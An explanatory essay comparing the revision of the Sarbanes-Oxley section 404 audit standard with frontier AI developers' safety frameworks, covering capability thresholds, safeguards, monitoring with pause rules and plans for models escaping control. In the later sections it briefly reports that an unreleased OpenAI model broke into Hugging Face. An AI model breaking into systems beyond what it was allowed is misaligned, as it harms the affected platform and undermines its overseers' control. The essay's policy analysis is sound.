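Much of the cost was fixed, so it weighed more heavily on small companies, according to *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016). The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirements for companies below the $75 million limit before Congress granted their exemption in 2010. Even under later, lighter rules, the GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption and first needed the outside audit. The GAO cautioned that its sample of 96 companies does not represent companies in general.

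### What the money bought

The 90 clients in the audit firms' study corrected an average of 271 control deficiencies each before the end of the first year and had about 77 each left to fix. Only five material weaknesses remained across the group, so at most 6 percent of the companies had one to report.

That share understates how many companies started with serious problems, because they had to disclose only the material weaknesses that remained at the end of the year. Nobody graded the 271 faults that companies had already fixed. Some could have been material weaknesses, and others may have been no worse than the missing initials in March.

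Serious faults in controls were probably more common at small companies, which were often the least able to afford the audit. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *The ABCs of Sarbanes-Oxley 404*, an SEC staff study found that among companies below the size limit that reported on their controls, about 28 percent called them ineffective. Like Audit Analytics, the staff linked outside audits of controls to fewer restated accounts.

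People who worked on controls saw benefits. *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Work*, a survey of 171 heads of internal audit and audit managers, identified improvements that came directly from the new evaluations. These respondents knew the controls well, but section 404 had also made their departments more important. Finance executives were less positive. In FEI's 2005 survey, 55 percent thought section 404 gave investors more confidence in a company's accounts, rising to 83 percent at the largest companies, yet 94 percent of all respondents said the costs exceeded the benefits. They had to manage the costs and so were well placed to judge them, but many of the benefits went to investors.

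Company accounts are more useful evidence than opinions. Researchers have compared companies that had to comply in the first two years with companies that did not, and found that the reliability of reported earnings improved more at those that had to. Part of the improvement may have come from a drop in deliberate misstatement.

*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares companies just above and below a size limit to separate the effect of section 404 from everything else that changed after Enron. US companies could delay compliance if their *public float*, the value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. A company with a float of $74 million should otherwise be much like one with $76 million, so if their results diverge when only the larger one has to comply, section 404 is the likely cause.

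Iliev found that compliance made companies report their earnings more conservatively. It also imposed costs, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. Investors seem to have thought that the more cautious accounts were worth less than they cost. This is probably the best evidence that the first version of section 404 left small companies worse off. It doesn't settle whether large companies were worse off too, since they could spread the fixed costs over far more revenue. A company's share price also leaves out any benefit to the wider market, such as greater trust in other companies' accounts.

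In theory, better accounts also make it cheaper for companies to raise money, because investors who trust the figures accept a lower return. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (2018) gives this as a reason section 404 might have encouraged investment, despite the common complaint that it did the opposite. But a lower cost of capital is difficult to trace to section 404, because so much else changed around the same time.

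*SOX after Ten Years*, a broad review of the research, concluded that the quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved since the act, but found only weak evidence that the act was the cause. It called the research on the act's net benefit to society inconclusive.

### Repairs, start-up costs and overcompliance

The excess spending that companies complained about in the first year consisted of start-up costs, overdue repairs and overcompliance, and only the overcompliance was waste. Start-up costs included training staff, buying software and documenting long-standing controls for the first time. GAO's *Internal Control* noted that public companies had not faced similar testing requirements before section 404, whereas auditors of federal agencies had tested controls for many years. Companies also paid to repair controls they had neglected, which Charles River Associates called "deferred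 maintenance". For example, if the wholesaler's sales manager had been able to print delivery receipts for years, the wholesaler would have needed to pay for that repair anyway.

None of the surveys asked companies to divide their spending this way, but the yearly totals allow a rough estimate. Start-up costs and overdue repairs should mostly disappear after a year or two. FEI's average fell by about $1.5 million between 2004 and 2006, while AS2 was still in force, which is a third of the first-year cost. It fell by another $1.2 million in 2007, when the PCAOB replaced AS2 with the lighter AS5. If that second fall came mainly from dropping unnecessary work by companies and auditors, overcompliance made up a little over a quarter of the first-year cost. The remaining 40 percent or so would be the normal cost of running and testing the system.

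This calculation could easily be wrong. Some of the early savings surely came from people learning which controls they could ignore, which would count as a reduction in overcompliance. Some of the later savings may only reflect a different group of respondents, and the $1.7 million that remained may have included more waste. The same surveys are compatible with an overcompliance share anywhere from a tenth to a half.

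The one-off third is even harder to divide. Repairs were probably the smaller part of it at large companies, because most already had substantial controls and, according to *Section 404 implementation*, the new requirements mainly added layers to them. FEI had an interest in that account, but it fits reasonably well with the audit firms' study, which found few material weaknesses. At small companies, more managers called their own controls ineffective, so repairs may well have taken a larger share.

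In FEI's surveys, auditors' fees fell by 13 percent in the second year and then almost stopped falling, unlike the rest of the bill. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that the fees averaged $1.2 million in 2006, down just 0.8 percent, while companies' own staff hours fell by 10 percent. If the first year's fees had mostly paid for learning a new job, fees should have dropped much further by the third year. But auditors still had to gather evidence on every significant account every year, and they still had more to fear from testing too little than too much.

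## How the audit standard was revised, and what the revision cost

Less than a year after the SEC approved AS2, the PCAOB admitted that audits of controls cost too much. About two years later, it replaced the standard with AS5, and costs fell, mainly at larger companies. Inspectors then began to find that auditors were testing too little, and some of the savings disappeared, although the standard's requirements had not changed.

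### From a public meeting to a new standard

On 13 April 2005, four weeks after the first assessments were due, the SEC spent a day hearing from companies, auditors and investors. Most supported the aim of section 404, but many complained about the cost. The PCAOB replied a month later in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005), conceding that costs had been "too high". It had made no detailed analysis of its own and cited FEI's survey instead.

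The board put much of the blame on auditors. Some had used the same checklist for every client and had sent junior staff to test routine controls for "endless hours". The board told auditors to combine the audit of controls with the audit of the accounts, plan each audit around the client's risks, start from company-wide controls, make more use of other people's work, and answer clients who asked for advice. In its view, AS2 had always allowed them to work this way.

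In *Balancing the Costs and Benefits of Auditing and Financial Reporting Regulation Post-SOX*, Palmrose (2010) put more of the blame on the text of AS2. Palmrose, an accounting professor who was the SEC's deputy chief accountant from 2006 to 2008, called the standard very prescriptive, on everything from walkthroughs to the number of sites. By 2006 the President and Congress were asking the SEC to fix the problem, and in May the SEC and the PCAOB each published a plan. The PCAOB still planned to amend AS2 rather than replace it, and some members of its advisory group advised against even that. Asked why the board was going ahead, a PCAOB staff member said it was "to keep it from collapsing under its own weight."

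The board published a draft of an entirely new standard on 19 December 2006 and received 175 letters about it. The SEC issued draft guidance for managers the same month. On 4 April 2007 the SEC's commissioners discussed both drafts in public, because the law did not allow all five to confer in private. The commissioners' staff said they had rejected suggestions that would save money by making the audits less effective.

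The SEC approved its guidance on 23 May, and the PCAOB adopted AS5 the next day. After another 37 letters, the SEC approved AS5 on 27 July, 27 months after the first meeting. Auditors had to use it for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007.

### What AS5 changed

The table draws on the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) and the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007).

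| Matter | AS2 | AS5 |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | Controls behind nearly every large figure | Controls that address a real risk of material error, starting from the greatest risks |
| Material weakness | "More than a remote likelihood" of a material error | "Reasonable possibility" of one |
| Other people's work | The auditor's own work supplies the principal evidence | The auditor may rely on competent and objective staff, especially where risk is low |
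| Earlier audits | Little use of past knowledge | Past knowledge can reduce this year's testing |
| Many sites | Tests cover "a large portion" of operations | Tests go where the risk is |
| Company size | Detailed procedures that suited small companies badly | The auditor fits the audit to size and complexity |
| Opinions | One on the controls, one on management's assessment | One, on the controls |

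The new definition of a material weakness hardly changed the threshold. It mainly restated the old meaning in words that were harder to misread. *PCAOB meeting re AS5* (Posner, 2006) quotes a complaint that the old definitions made auditors worry about unlikely hypothetical situations.

Dropping the auditor's opinion on management's assessment probably mattered more, because it gave managers less reason to copy their auditors' methods. Some companies and professional bodies would have preferred to keep that opinion and drop the one on the controls themselves. The SEC refused, arguing that an auditor who only reviewed managers' work might not learn whether their conclusion was correct.

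The SEC also gave managers their own guidance, and a rule it adopted alongside that guidance made following it one accepted way to meet the requirement (SEC, 2007). Palmrose's team reduced the guidance to two questions for the heads of small companies: Do my employees know what they need to do to get the accounts right? And how do I know that they did it?

### The monthly calculation again

At the furniture wholesaler, an assistant still recalculates the $25,000 depreciation charge each month and forgets to initial the sheet in March. But the finance director compares every month's costs with the budget, and investigates any depreciation charge that differs from it by more than $5,000. Errors too small for the director to investigate would add up to at most $60,000 a year, which is too little to matter in these accounts.

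Under AS5, if a company-wide control is precise enough to catch a material error, the auditor does not have to test lesser controls that address the same risk. The auditor can test the director's review, record why the assistant's check does not need testing, and ignore March.

Suppose the wholesaler now spends three hours on the assistant's control and the auditor spends one. At the same invented rates, the control costs $350 a year, compared with $1,500 in the lean version under AS2 and $3,500 in the cautious one. If all 300 routine controls brought the same savings, the wholesaler would save between $345,000 and $945,000 a year.

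Some of that money would have to go towards testing the director's review more thoroughly, because it now stands in for many smaller controls. The review is also harder to test, since an auditor can see at a glance whether a sheet is initialled but has to judge how carefully a director read a page of figures.

### What happened to costs

Economists at the SEC (2009) surveyed finance executives in the winter of 2008–09. About 35 percent replied, compared with around 5 percent in most studies of section 404. Among companies that had the outside audit, the average total cost of compliance fell by 19 percent, from $2.87 million in the year before the 2007 reforms to $2.33 million in the year after. The part of the audit fee that executives attributed to controls fell by 21 percent. Companies with a public float below $75 million reported a smaller drop, which could have been due to chance.

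FEI's surveys start from almost the same average for 2006 but show a fall about twice as large. If the SEC's figure is more accurate, overcompliance probably made up a smaller share of first-year costs than FEI's numbers imply. Both figures are uncertain because, as Palmrose pointed out, most companies did not track these costs separately, and auditors did one combined audit, so executives had to estimate how much of the fee went on controls.

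Studies of total audit fees avoid that problem. *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing* (Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon, 2010) compared fees under AS5 with the fees expected under AS2. Fees under AS5 were lower on average and rose with the client's risk of fraud, which they had not done under AS2. This is good evidence that auditors both reduced their effort and shifted it towards risk. *The Impact of PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 5 on Audit Fees* (2012) studied a large sample of companies above the size limit and also found lower fees, with no sign that audit quality had fallen.

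Relief came later for smaller companies and did not last. McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited summarised their research on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. Like Iliev, they compared companies on either side of the $75 million limit, but they followed them from 2004 to 2015. Over that period, companies that needed the outside audit paid about 50 percent more in audit fees than similar companies that did not. The gap shrank in 2009 and 2010, rather than immediately in 2007, and from 2011 it was back to roughly its early level.

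### The inspectors change direction

The likely cause of the rebound is the PCAOB's 2006 promise to inspect audit firms for efficiency. The stock exchange NASDAQ even suggested that it might fine auditors for testing too much. Palmrose thought the promise was a mistake, because an auditor cannot know beforehand which tests will prove unnecessary, and because a standard sets a minimum amount of work, not a maximum.

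By 2010 the inspectors had the opposite concern, that auditors were gathering too little evidence. In 46 of the 309 combined audits they examined from that year's inspections, or 15 percent, the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion on controls, Investment Executive reported. The share rose to 22 percent in the 2011 inspections, although some of those reports were not yet final, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with Audits of Internal Controls*. In each year, more than four-fifths of the deficient audits also lacked enough evidence for the opinion on the accounts. Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB finds common threads in ICFR audit deficiencies* (2012) listed common failings, including too little testing of controls and poor evaluation of the faults auditors found.

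In October 2013 the PCAOB's staff issued a practice alert, a document that explains how to apply existing rules. It covered how to choose controls for testing, deal with computer systems, and test reviews by management (Journal of Accountancy, *Auditing*, 2014). The wholesaler's finance director performs that kind of review. If the director checks the figures mentally and files nothing, the auditor has little to show an inspector. The obvious remedy is for the director to keep notes on every difference, including the ones that turned out not to matter. Davis Polk's *Audit Committees Encouraged to Review PCAOB Concerns on Internal Control Audits* reports that the alert also suggested boards ask their auditors about past deficiencies and what the auditors were doing about them, which gave boards a reason to press for more work.

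Auditors and finance executives told the GAO that this attention had increased paperwork and fees. In the GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a member of one company's audit committee says the auditor's hours spent testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024. The audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million, which the member said was out of proportion to the company's growth. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently.

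The officials are right about the text, but McCallen and colleagues' results make it hard to believe that enforcement had no effect. Two of the letters about AS5 had warned in 2007 that auditors would have little reason to change their habits unless inspectors changed theirs. It is less certain how far costs have risen across all companies. Surveys by the consultancy Protiviti found that companies' internal costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023.

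COSO revised its framework in the same year as the alert. It kept the five components and divided them into 17 principles, which KPMG's *The COSO 2013 Framework* lists on a single page. Principle 8, for example, is that the organisation considers the potential for fraud when it assesses risks. Only three of the 17 concern control activities, so Rito, the Kmart auditor, would probably have made the same complaint as in 1991. The principles are more specific than the components and easier to test against, but they also make it easy to treat an assessment as a checklist of 17 items.

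### Who no longer needs the audit

Lighter audits did not satisfy small companies, which won their permanent exemption in 2010. The SEC's staff then studied whether to also exempt companies with a float of up to $250 million. They advised against it because they found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011).

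Congress widened the exemption the following year anyway. Since 2012, "emerging growth companies" have been able to skip the audit for up to five years if their annual revenue is below a limit, which was $1.235 billion in June 2025. In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with a float of up to $700 million and revenue below $100 million, such as biotechnology firms that are years from selling a product.

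The exemption saves companies money. One exempt biotechnology company told the GAO that the audit would double its auditor's fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

The harm is harder to find, at least among the smallest companies. About 2.5 percent of them had to make a material correction to their accounts each year from 2014 to 2016, according to the SEC, compared with 2.7 percent of companies in the next size group, which needed the audit. McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that the audit made accounts more reliable at companies near the limit.

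Emerging growth companies corrected their accounts more often, at 4 percent a year. They tend to be young, which may explain the difference. But two studies the GAO reviewed found signs that investors knew less about these companies and wanted a larger discount to buy their shares. The exemption seems easier to defend for a company worth $50 million than for one with $1 billion in revenue, which could presumably afford the audit.

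By June 2025 the PCAOB had renumbered AS5 as AS 2201 but not replaced it. Larger companies still needed the outside audit, and Congress was considering further relief for newly listed ones.

### Whether weaknesses got through

Researchers found that auditors were less likely to identify material weaknesses under AS5 than under AS2. Auditors may have looked less hard, or companies may have had fewer weaknesses left after several years of repairs. The number of companies correcting their accounts peaked in 2006, before AS5, and did not peak again until 2021. This is some evidence against the idea that AS5 let many errors through, though undiscovered errors are never corrected.

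The inspection results are the most worrying evidence. The inspectors applied AS5 itself, so the audits they faulted fell short even of the relaxed standard, and the problem was not skipped details such as the initials on a depreciation sheet. But an auditor with too little evidence has not necessarily missed anything. The rates also cover only audits under AS5, so they can't show that auditors had done better before.

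Still, AS5 relies on auditors' judgement, which makes thin work easier to defend than it would be under a standard that prescribes procedures. AS5 probably did lead auditors to miss some weaknesses, more because their habits became less rigorous than because they were allowed to skip testing low-risk controls.

Auditors' warnings about controls are unreliable. The GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Only 34 percent had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before, and the rest had received a favourable one.

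### Why revision was possible

The PCAOB controlled the text of the standard, so once it had rewritten it and the SEC had approved the change, every auditor of a US public company had to follow the new version. Six separate lists under the accord would leave no common text to correct. Even with a common text, 27 months would be a long time to wait for a correction in AI.

The board also had a figure for the costs. Companies' early warnings had not persuaded it, but it changed its mind after the bills arrived and FEI added them up. Nobody could produce a similar figure for the benefits. The SEC's economists had to rely on executives' impressions, and their colleagues interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other users of accounts, most of whom thought the benefits had not changed much over time. Companies could therefore see excessive testing in their audit bills within a year, but insufficient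 testing came to light only when inspectors reviewed the auditors' files.

The companies that paid for the audits complained publicly, and so did others. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2007), which represents small businesses within the US government, held its own meeting on the drafts and wrote to both regulators. The Council of Institutional Investors and California's public pension fund supported AS5 too, which made it harder to dismiss the new standard as a favour to management.

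The excesses of the first version did lasting harm that none of the surveys measured. In 2007 the SEC was planning to have companies label the figures in their accounts so that computers could read them. When someone at a public meeting suggested outside checks on the labels, its chairman, Christopher Cox, said requiring them would be a good way to make sure the project suffered "crib death". Palmrose, whose staff tried to change such views, blamed the experience with section 404 for them. The SEC went ahead without requiring the checks.

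## What the companies' frameworks share, and where they differ

Unlike auditors under AS2 and AS5, frontier AI developers each follow their own framework. By late 2026 these frameworks covered much the same dangers and procedure, but they set different thresholds, and the leading companies had mostly declined to commit to particular controls.

### From one policy to twelve

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own policies. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies, so at least eight of the twenty companies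 had not published one by December 2025.

METR identified nine elements that recur in the twelve policies and counted how many policies contain each.

| Element | Policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on models in use | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |
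| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

Together these make up a procedure. A company decides which abilities would be dangerous, tests for them, adds protection when it finds them, and stops if it can't protect the model well enough. Someone oversees the process, and the company revises the policy as it learns.

The companies also largely agree on the risks. In METR's list of what each policy covers, eleven of the twelve mention biological or chemical weapons in some form. Ten mention cyberattacks, or eleven if Cohere's entry for malware counts. Only six mention AI that automates AI research. Cohere differs from the rest because its policy deals with harms such as insecure code and illegal discrimination rather than catastrophes.

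A count like this can make the policies look more alike than they are. Microsoft and xAI both count as having thresholds, but Microsoft describes its thresholds in words because it thinks the science is too immature for anything more precise, while xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores.

### How much the policies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure what the policies commit companies to. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, scored all twelve companies on each, and published a reason for every score.

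Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A catalogue that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion from all twelve policies would have scored only 54 percent.

The gap between the best and the typical commitments was widest in governance, meaning who decides and who checks. The best governance commitments combined would have scored 75 percent, against a median of 20. In risk analysis, the best combined would have scored only 39 percent, against a median of 17. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries but may still have to invent ways of analysing AI risk. If so, the governance part of a shared standard is probably easier to write than the part on risk analysis.

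Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. None reached 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, partly because the policies use words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Plans for handling models that escape human control were mostly research directions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, the department that did much of the work under section 404.

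METR found accountability measures in all twelve policies, but the median governance score is 20 percent, because a policy can state an intention to have oversight without giving anyone the power to exercise it. METR also found conditions for halting development in eight policies, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedge actions like pausing with phrases such as "may consider".

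The researchers scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down, so a low score does not show that the company is careless. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and another team might have scored some commitments differently. The criteria came from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, and others, and may be harsh for a field this young. In auditing terms, the study covers only part of design effectiveness and none of operating effectiveness.

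### Three companies and three risks

The three companies that published first have all revised their policies since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still used it to rate a new model in September. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

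OpenAI sets two thresholds for each risk, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", at which it says a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes steps to reduce it. The table paraphrases the first threshold for each risk. For Google DeepMind, it relies on METR's extracts from the September 2025 version of the company's framework.

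| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | The model helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
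| Cyberattack | No threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws | The general definition: a heightened risk of severe harm |
| Automated AI research | The model could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | The model is worth a very good mid-career engineer to every researcher, compared with 2024 | The general definition: a heightened risk of severe harm |

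The wording is closest on biology, where all three companies worry about people who could not build a weapon on their own. But OpenAI's High threshold requires only help with creating a threat, so it would probably cover a model that could teach a student to produce a known agent but not to use it. Under Anthropic's wording, the student must also be able to deploy the agent. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For its higher threshold, on entirely new weapons, Anthropic compares a model with the best models of 2023.

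The required safeguards are harder to compare. Anthropic plans to maintain its "ASL-3" protections, which include *classifiers* (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security for the model's weights. OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse that meet its "High standard" before it releases the model. Google DeepMind promises plans to reduce the risk when a model reaches the level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, describes a new "Security Level 2+" standard. A minister who read that one company met ASL-3, another met High and a third met Level 2+ would be no better able to compare their safeguards than to compare the findings from Alder and Birch.

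Anthropic cites level 4 of RAND's security levels as roughly what the industry would need for models that could help create new weapons, but it does not promise to reach that level itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's is double the fastest pace of progress a company had managed without AI. It means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied a model's effective scale by 9, the doubled year would multiply it by 81. For OpenAI's Critical level, the test of speed is a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI took over so much of a company's work that progress ran at three times its fastest pace without AI, and seemed likely to speed up further, the company would have passed Anthropic's threshold but might not have reached OpenAI's.

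OpenAI would almost certainly rate it High, a level that requires only better security for this risk. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's plans include logging all critical development work, having AI search the logs for signs of trouble, and publishing the results for an outside expert to review. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* now treats automated research and misaligned models as one area of risk.

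All three companies mainly judge the evidence themselves. OpenAI's staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, with a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. An internal group reviews both reports, and the company's leaders decide. Google DeepMind (2025) combines early-warning tests with a broader assessment and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months arguing that the risks are under control. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight main claims about misaligned models, one of which is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. An auditor could assess that claim, but not by checking a sample of records for signatures.

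### One model, two verdicts

Suppose Birch builds a model that can read the code of an office program, find a flaw and write a working attack without human help. In tests it succeeds on 30 of 100 programs.

The model counts as High under OpenAI's wording because it automates both the discovery and the exploitation of useful flaws. Birch would need stronger security. It would also need safeguards against malicious users before releasing the model, and safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before using it widely inside the company.

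Google DeepMind's definition requires Birch to trace a path from the model to severe harm. Suppose the 30 programs mostly serve small firms, their makers fix flaws within a week, and criminals can already buy similar attacks. Birch estimates that releasing the model without safeguards would cause an extra $400 million of damage a year. By comparison, OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or thousands of people killed or gravely injured. Birch could reasonably conclude that the model falls short of a Critical Capability Level. It might still reach one of the "Tracked Capability Levels" that Google DeepMind added in some areas in April 2026.

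A reviewer who expected the makers to take months to finish their repairs could apply the same definition and disagree. OpenAI's test leaves less room for such disagreement because it depends more on what the model can do and less on how others respond. It still leaves some, because OpenAI's staff also weigh the evidence as a whole.

A model could also get the opposite pair of verdicts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that AI might make human hackers far more productive before it automates their work. Such a model could add severe harm without clearly qualifying as High. OpenAI gives automation only as an example, so it could still rate the model High but would not have to.

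Neither model would cross a cyber threshold at Anthropic, because its policy has none. Anthropic could still restrict them under its other rules. But three companies could each follow their own policy exactly and still treat the same model in three different ways, which is one reason some researchers want common thresholds first.

### How Anthropic moved away from a list

Anthropic started out with something like a control catalogue. Its 2023 policy defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of required controls, and set rules for testing, such as running tests every three months and leaving a sixfold safety margin.

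After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2 of its framework, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced many of the specific safeguards with the results they had to achieve. The PCAOB made a similar change when it replaced AS2 with AS5, but its inspectors kept checking auditors' work.

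After a smaller revision in May 2025, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may be right, but the revision meant that Alder's objective, that no employee can take a copy out alone, went further than the ASL-3 standard.

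Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not unconditionally commit Anthropic to taking the industry-wide measures alone. It also drops the lists of controls for future models, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid". Under the new version, a developer should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low.

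In return, Anthropic took on new duties to publish. Besides the risk reports, it now keeps a public list of safety goals and grades its own progress. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with the reward programme it had run from April to September. The goal had a target, a test and a deadline, which is more than most commitments in the frameworks have, but Anthropic chose all three and judged the result itself.

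*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomed the extra openness but noted that it still relied mostly on Anthropic's own reporting. The reviewers preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. The company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body alongside the board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and agreed to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report.

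Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research twice, in April and July, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July version clarified that a steady pace of progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. In November the company activated this part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. As a result, it must now get an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and leaves out important information.

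Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years, whereas the PCAOB took more than two years to replace one standard. A company needs nobody else's approval to change its own text, so it can weaken the text as quickly as it can fix it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened commitments without a clear justification. Their scores and METR's counts predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's 34 percent applies to a version that is no longer in force.

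### Controls, tests and pass marks

The companies' frameworks list the same risks and outline the same process, but they have no common set of controls, tests of those controls or thresholds for passing them. This is partly deliberate. OpenAI lists possible safeguards in an appendix to its framework but warns readers not to treat it as a definitive checklist. According to the same critique of that framework, its safeguards against misuse are sensible, but it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

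The companies do have controls and sometimes publish them. In October 2024 Anthropic described its planned security measures under 17 headings, though it called the descriptions "non-binding". One measure would end permanent access to the weights, so employees would have to give a reason and get approval each time. Another would plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Many of the measures could go into a catalogue almost unchanged, and an auditor could test the access rule much as the reviewer tested Alder's export approvals.

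OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows the risk of setting a threshold before anyone has written the controls for it. The 2025 version of its framework required the company to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

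OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next and putting its largest planned training run on hold. It also began to isolate risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

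On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical. Some work on Astra had continued under the new rules, though much of it was still paused in mid-August. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on whether those rules were good enough for a Critical model. The 2025 framework had not yet defined "good enough", so OpenAI had to set that standard while deciding whether it had met it.

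In November OpenAI set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release that are more specific than the framework they supplement. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, training takes place without an internet connection, and the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. An auditor could time this, but it would be harder to judge whether 35 seconds is fast enough, because that depends on how much damage the model could do in the meantime.

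## The case for companies writing the standard themselves

OpenAI's own staff chose the 35-second limit, and an outsider unfamiliar with the system would have struggled to pick a better number. Supporters of self-regulation apply the same reasoning to the whole standard and want the frontier companies to write it, much as accountants wrote the COSO framework. The companies know the systems, can revise a text quickly, and need a common minimum so that they don't undercut one another. The White House accord and SAFA, a standards body that three of the companies are planning, both rest on this view. The argument is much more convincing as a case for letting companies draft the controls than for giving them the final say.

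### Knowledge, speed and a common minimum

After the signing, President Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex, Duball reported. If a regulator ordered Birch to block every transfer of model weights out of its main data centre, the rule would halt ordinary work, because Birch's engineers send weights to a second data centre several times a day. They would soon demand a blanket exemption. One of those engineers would have known to restrict the destinations instead.

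Testing is also expensive. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate engineers and a great deal of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

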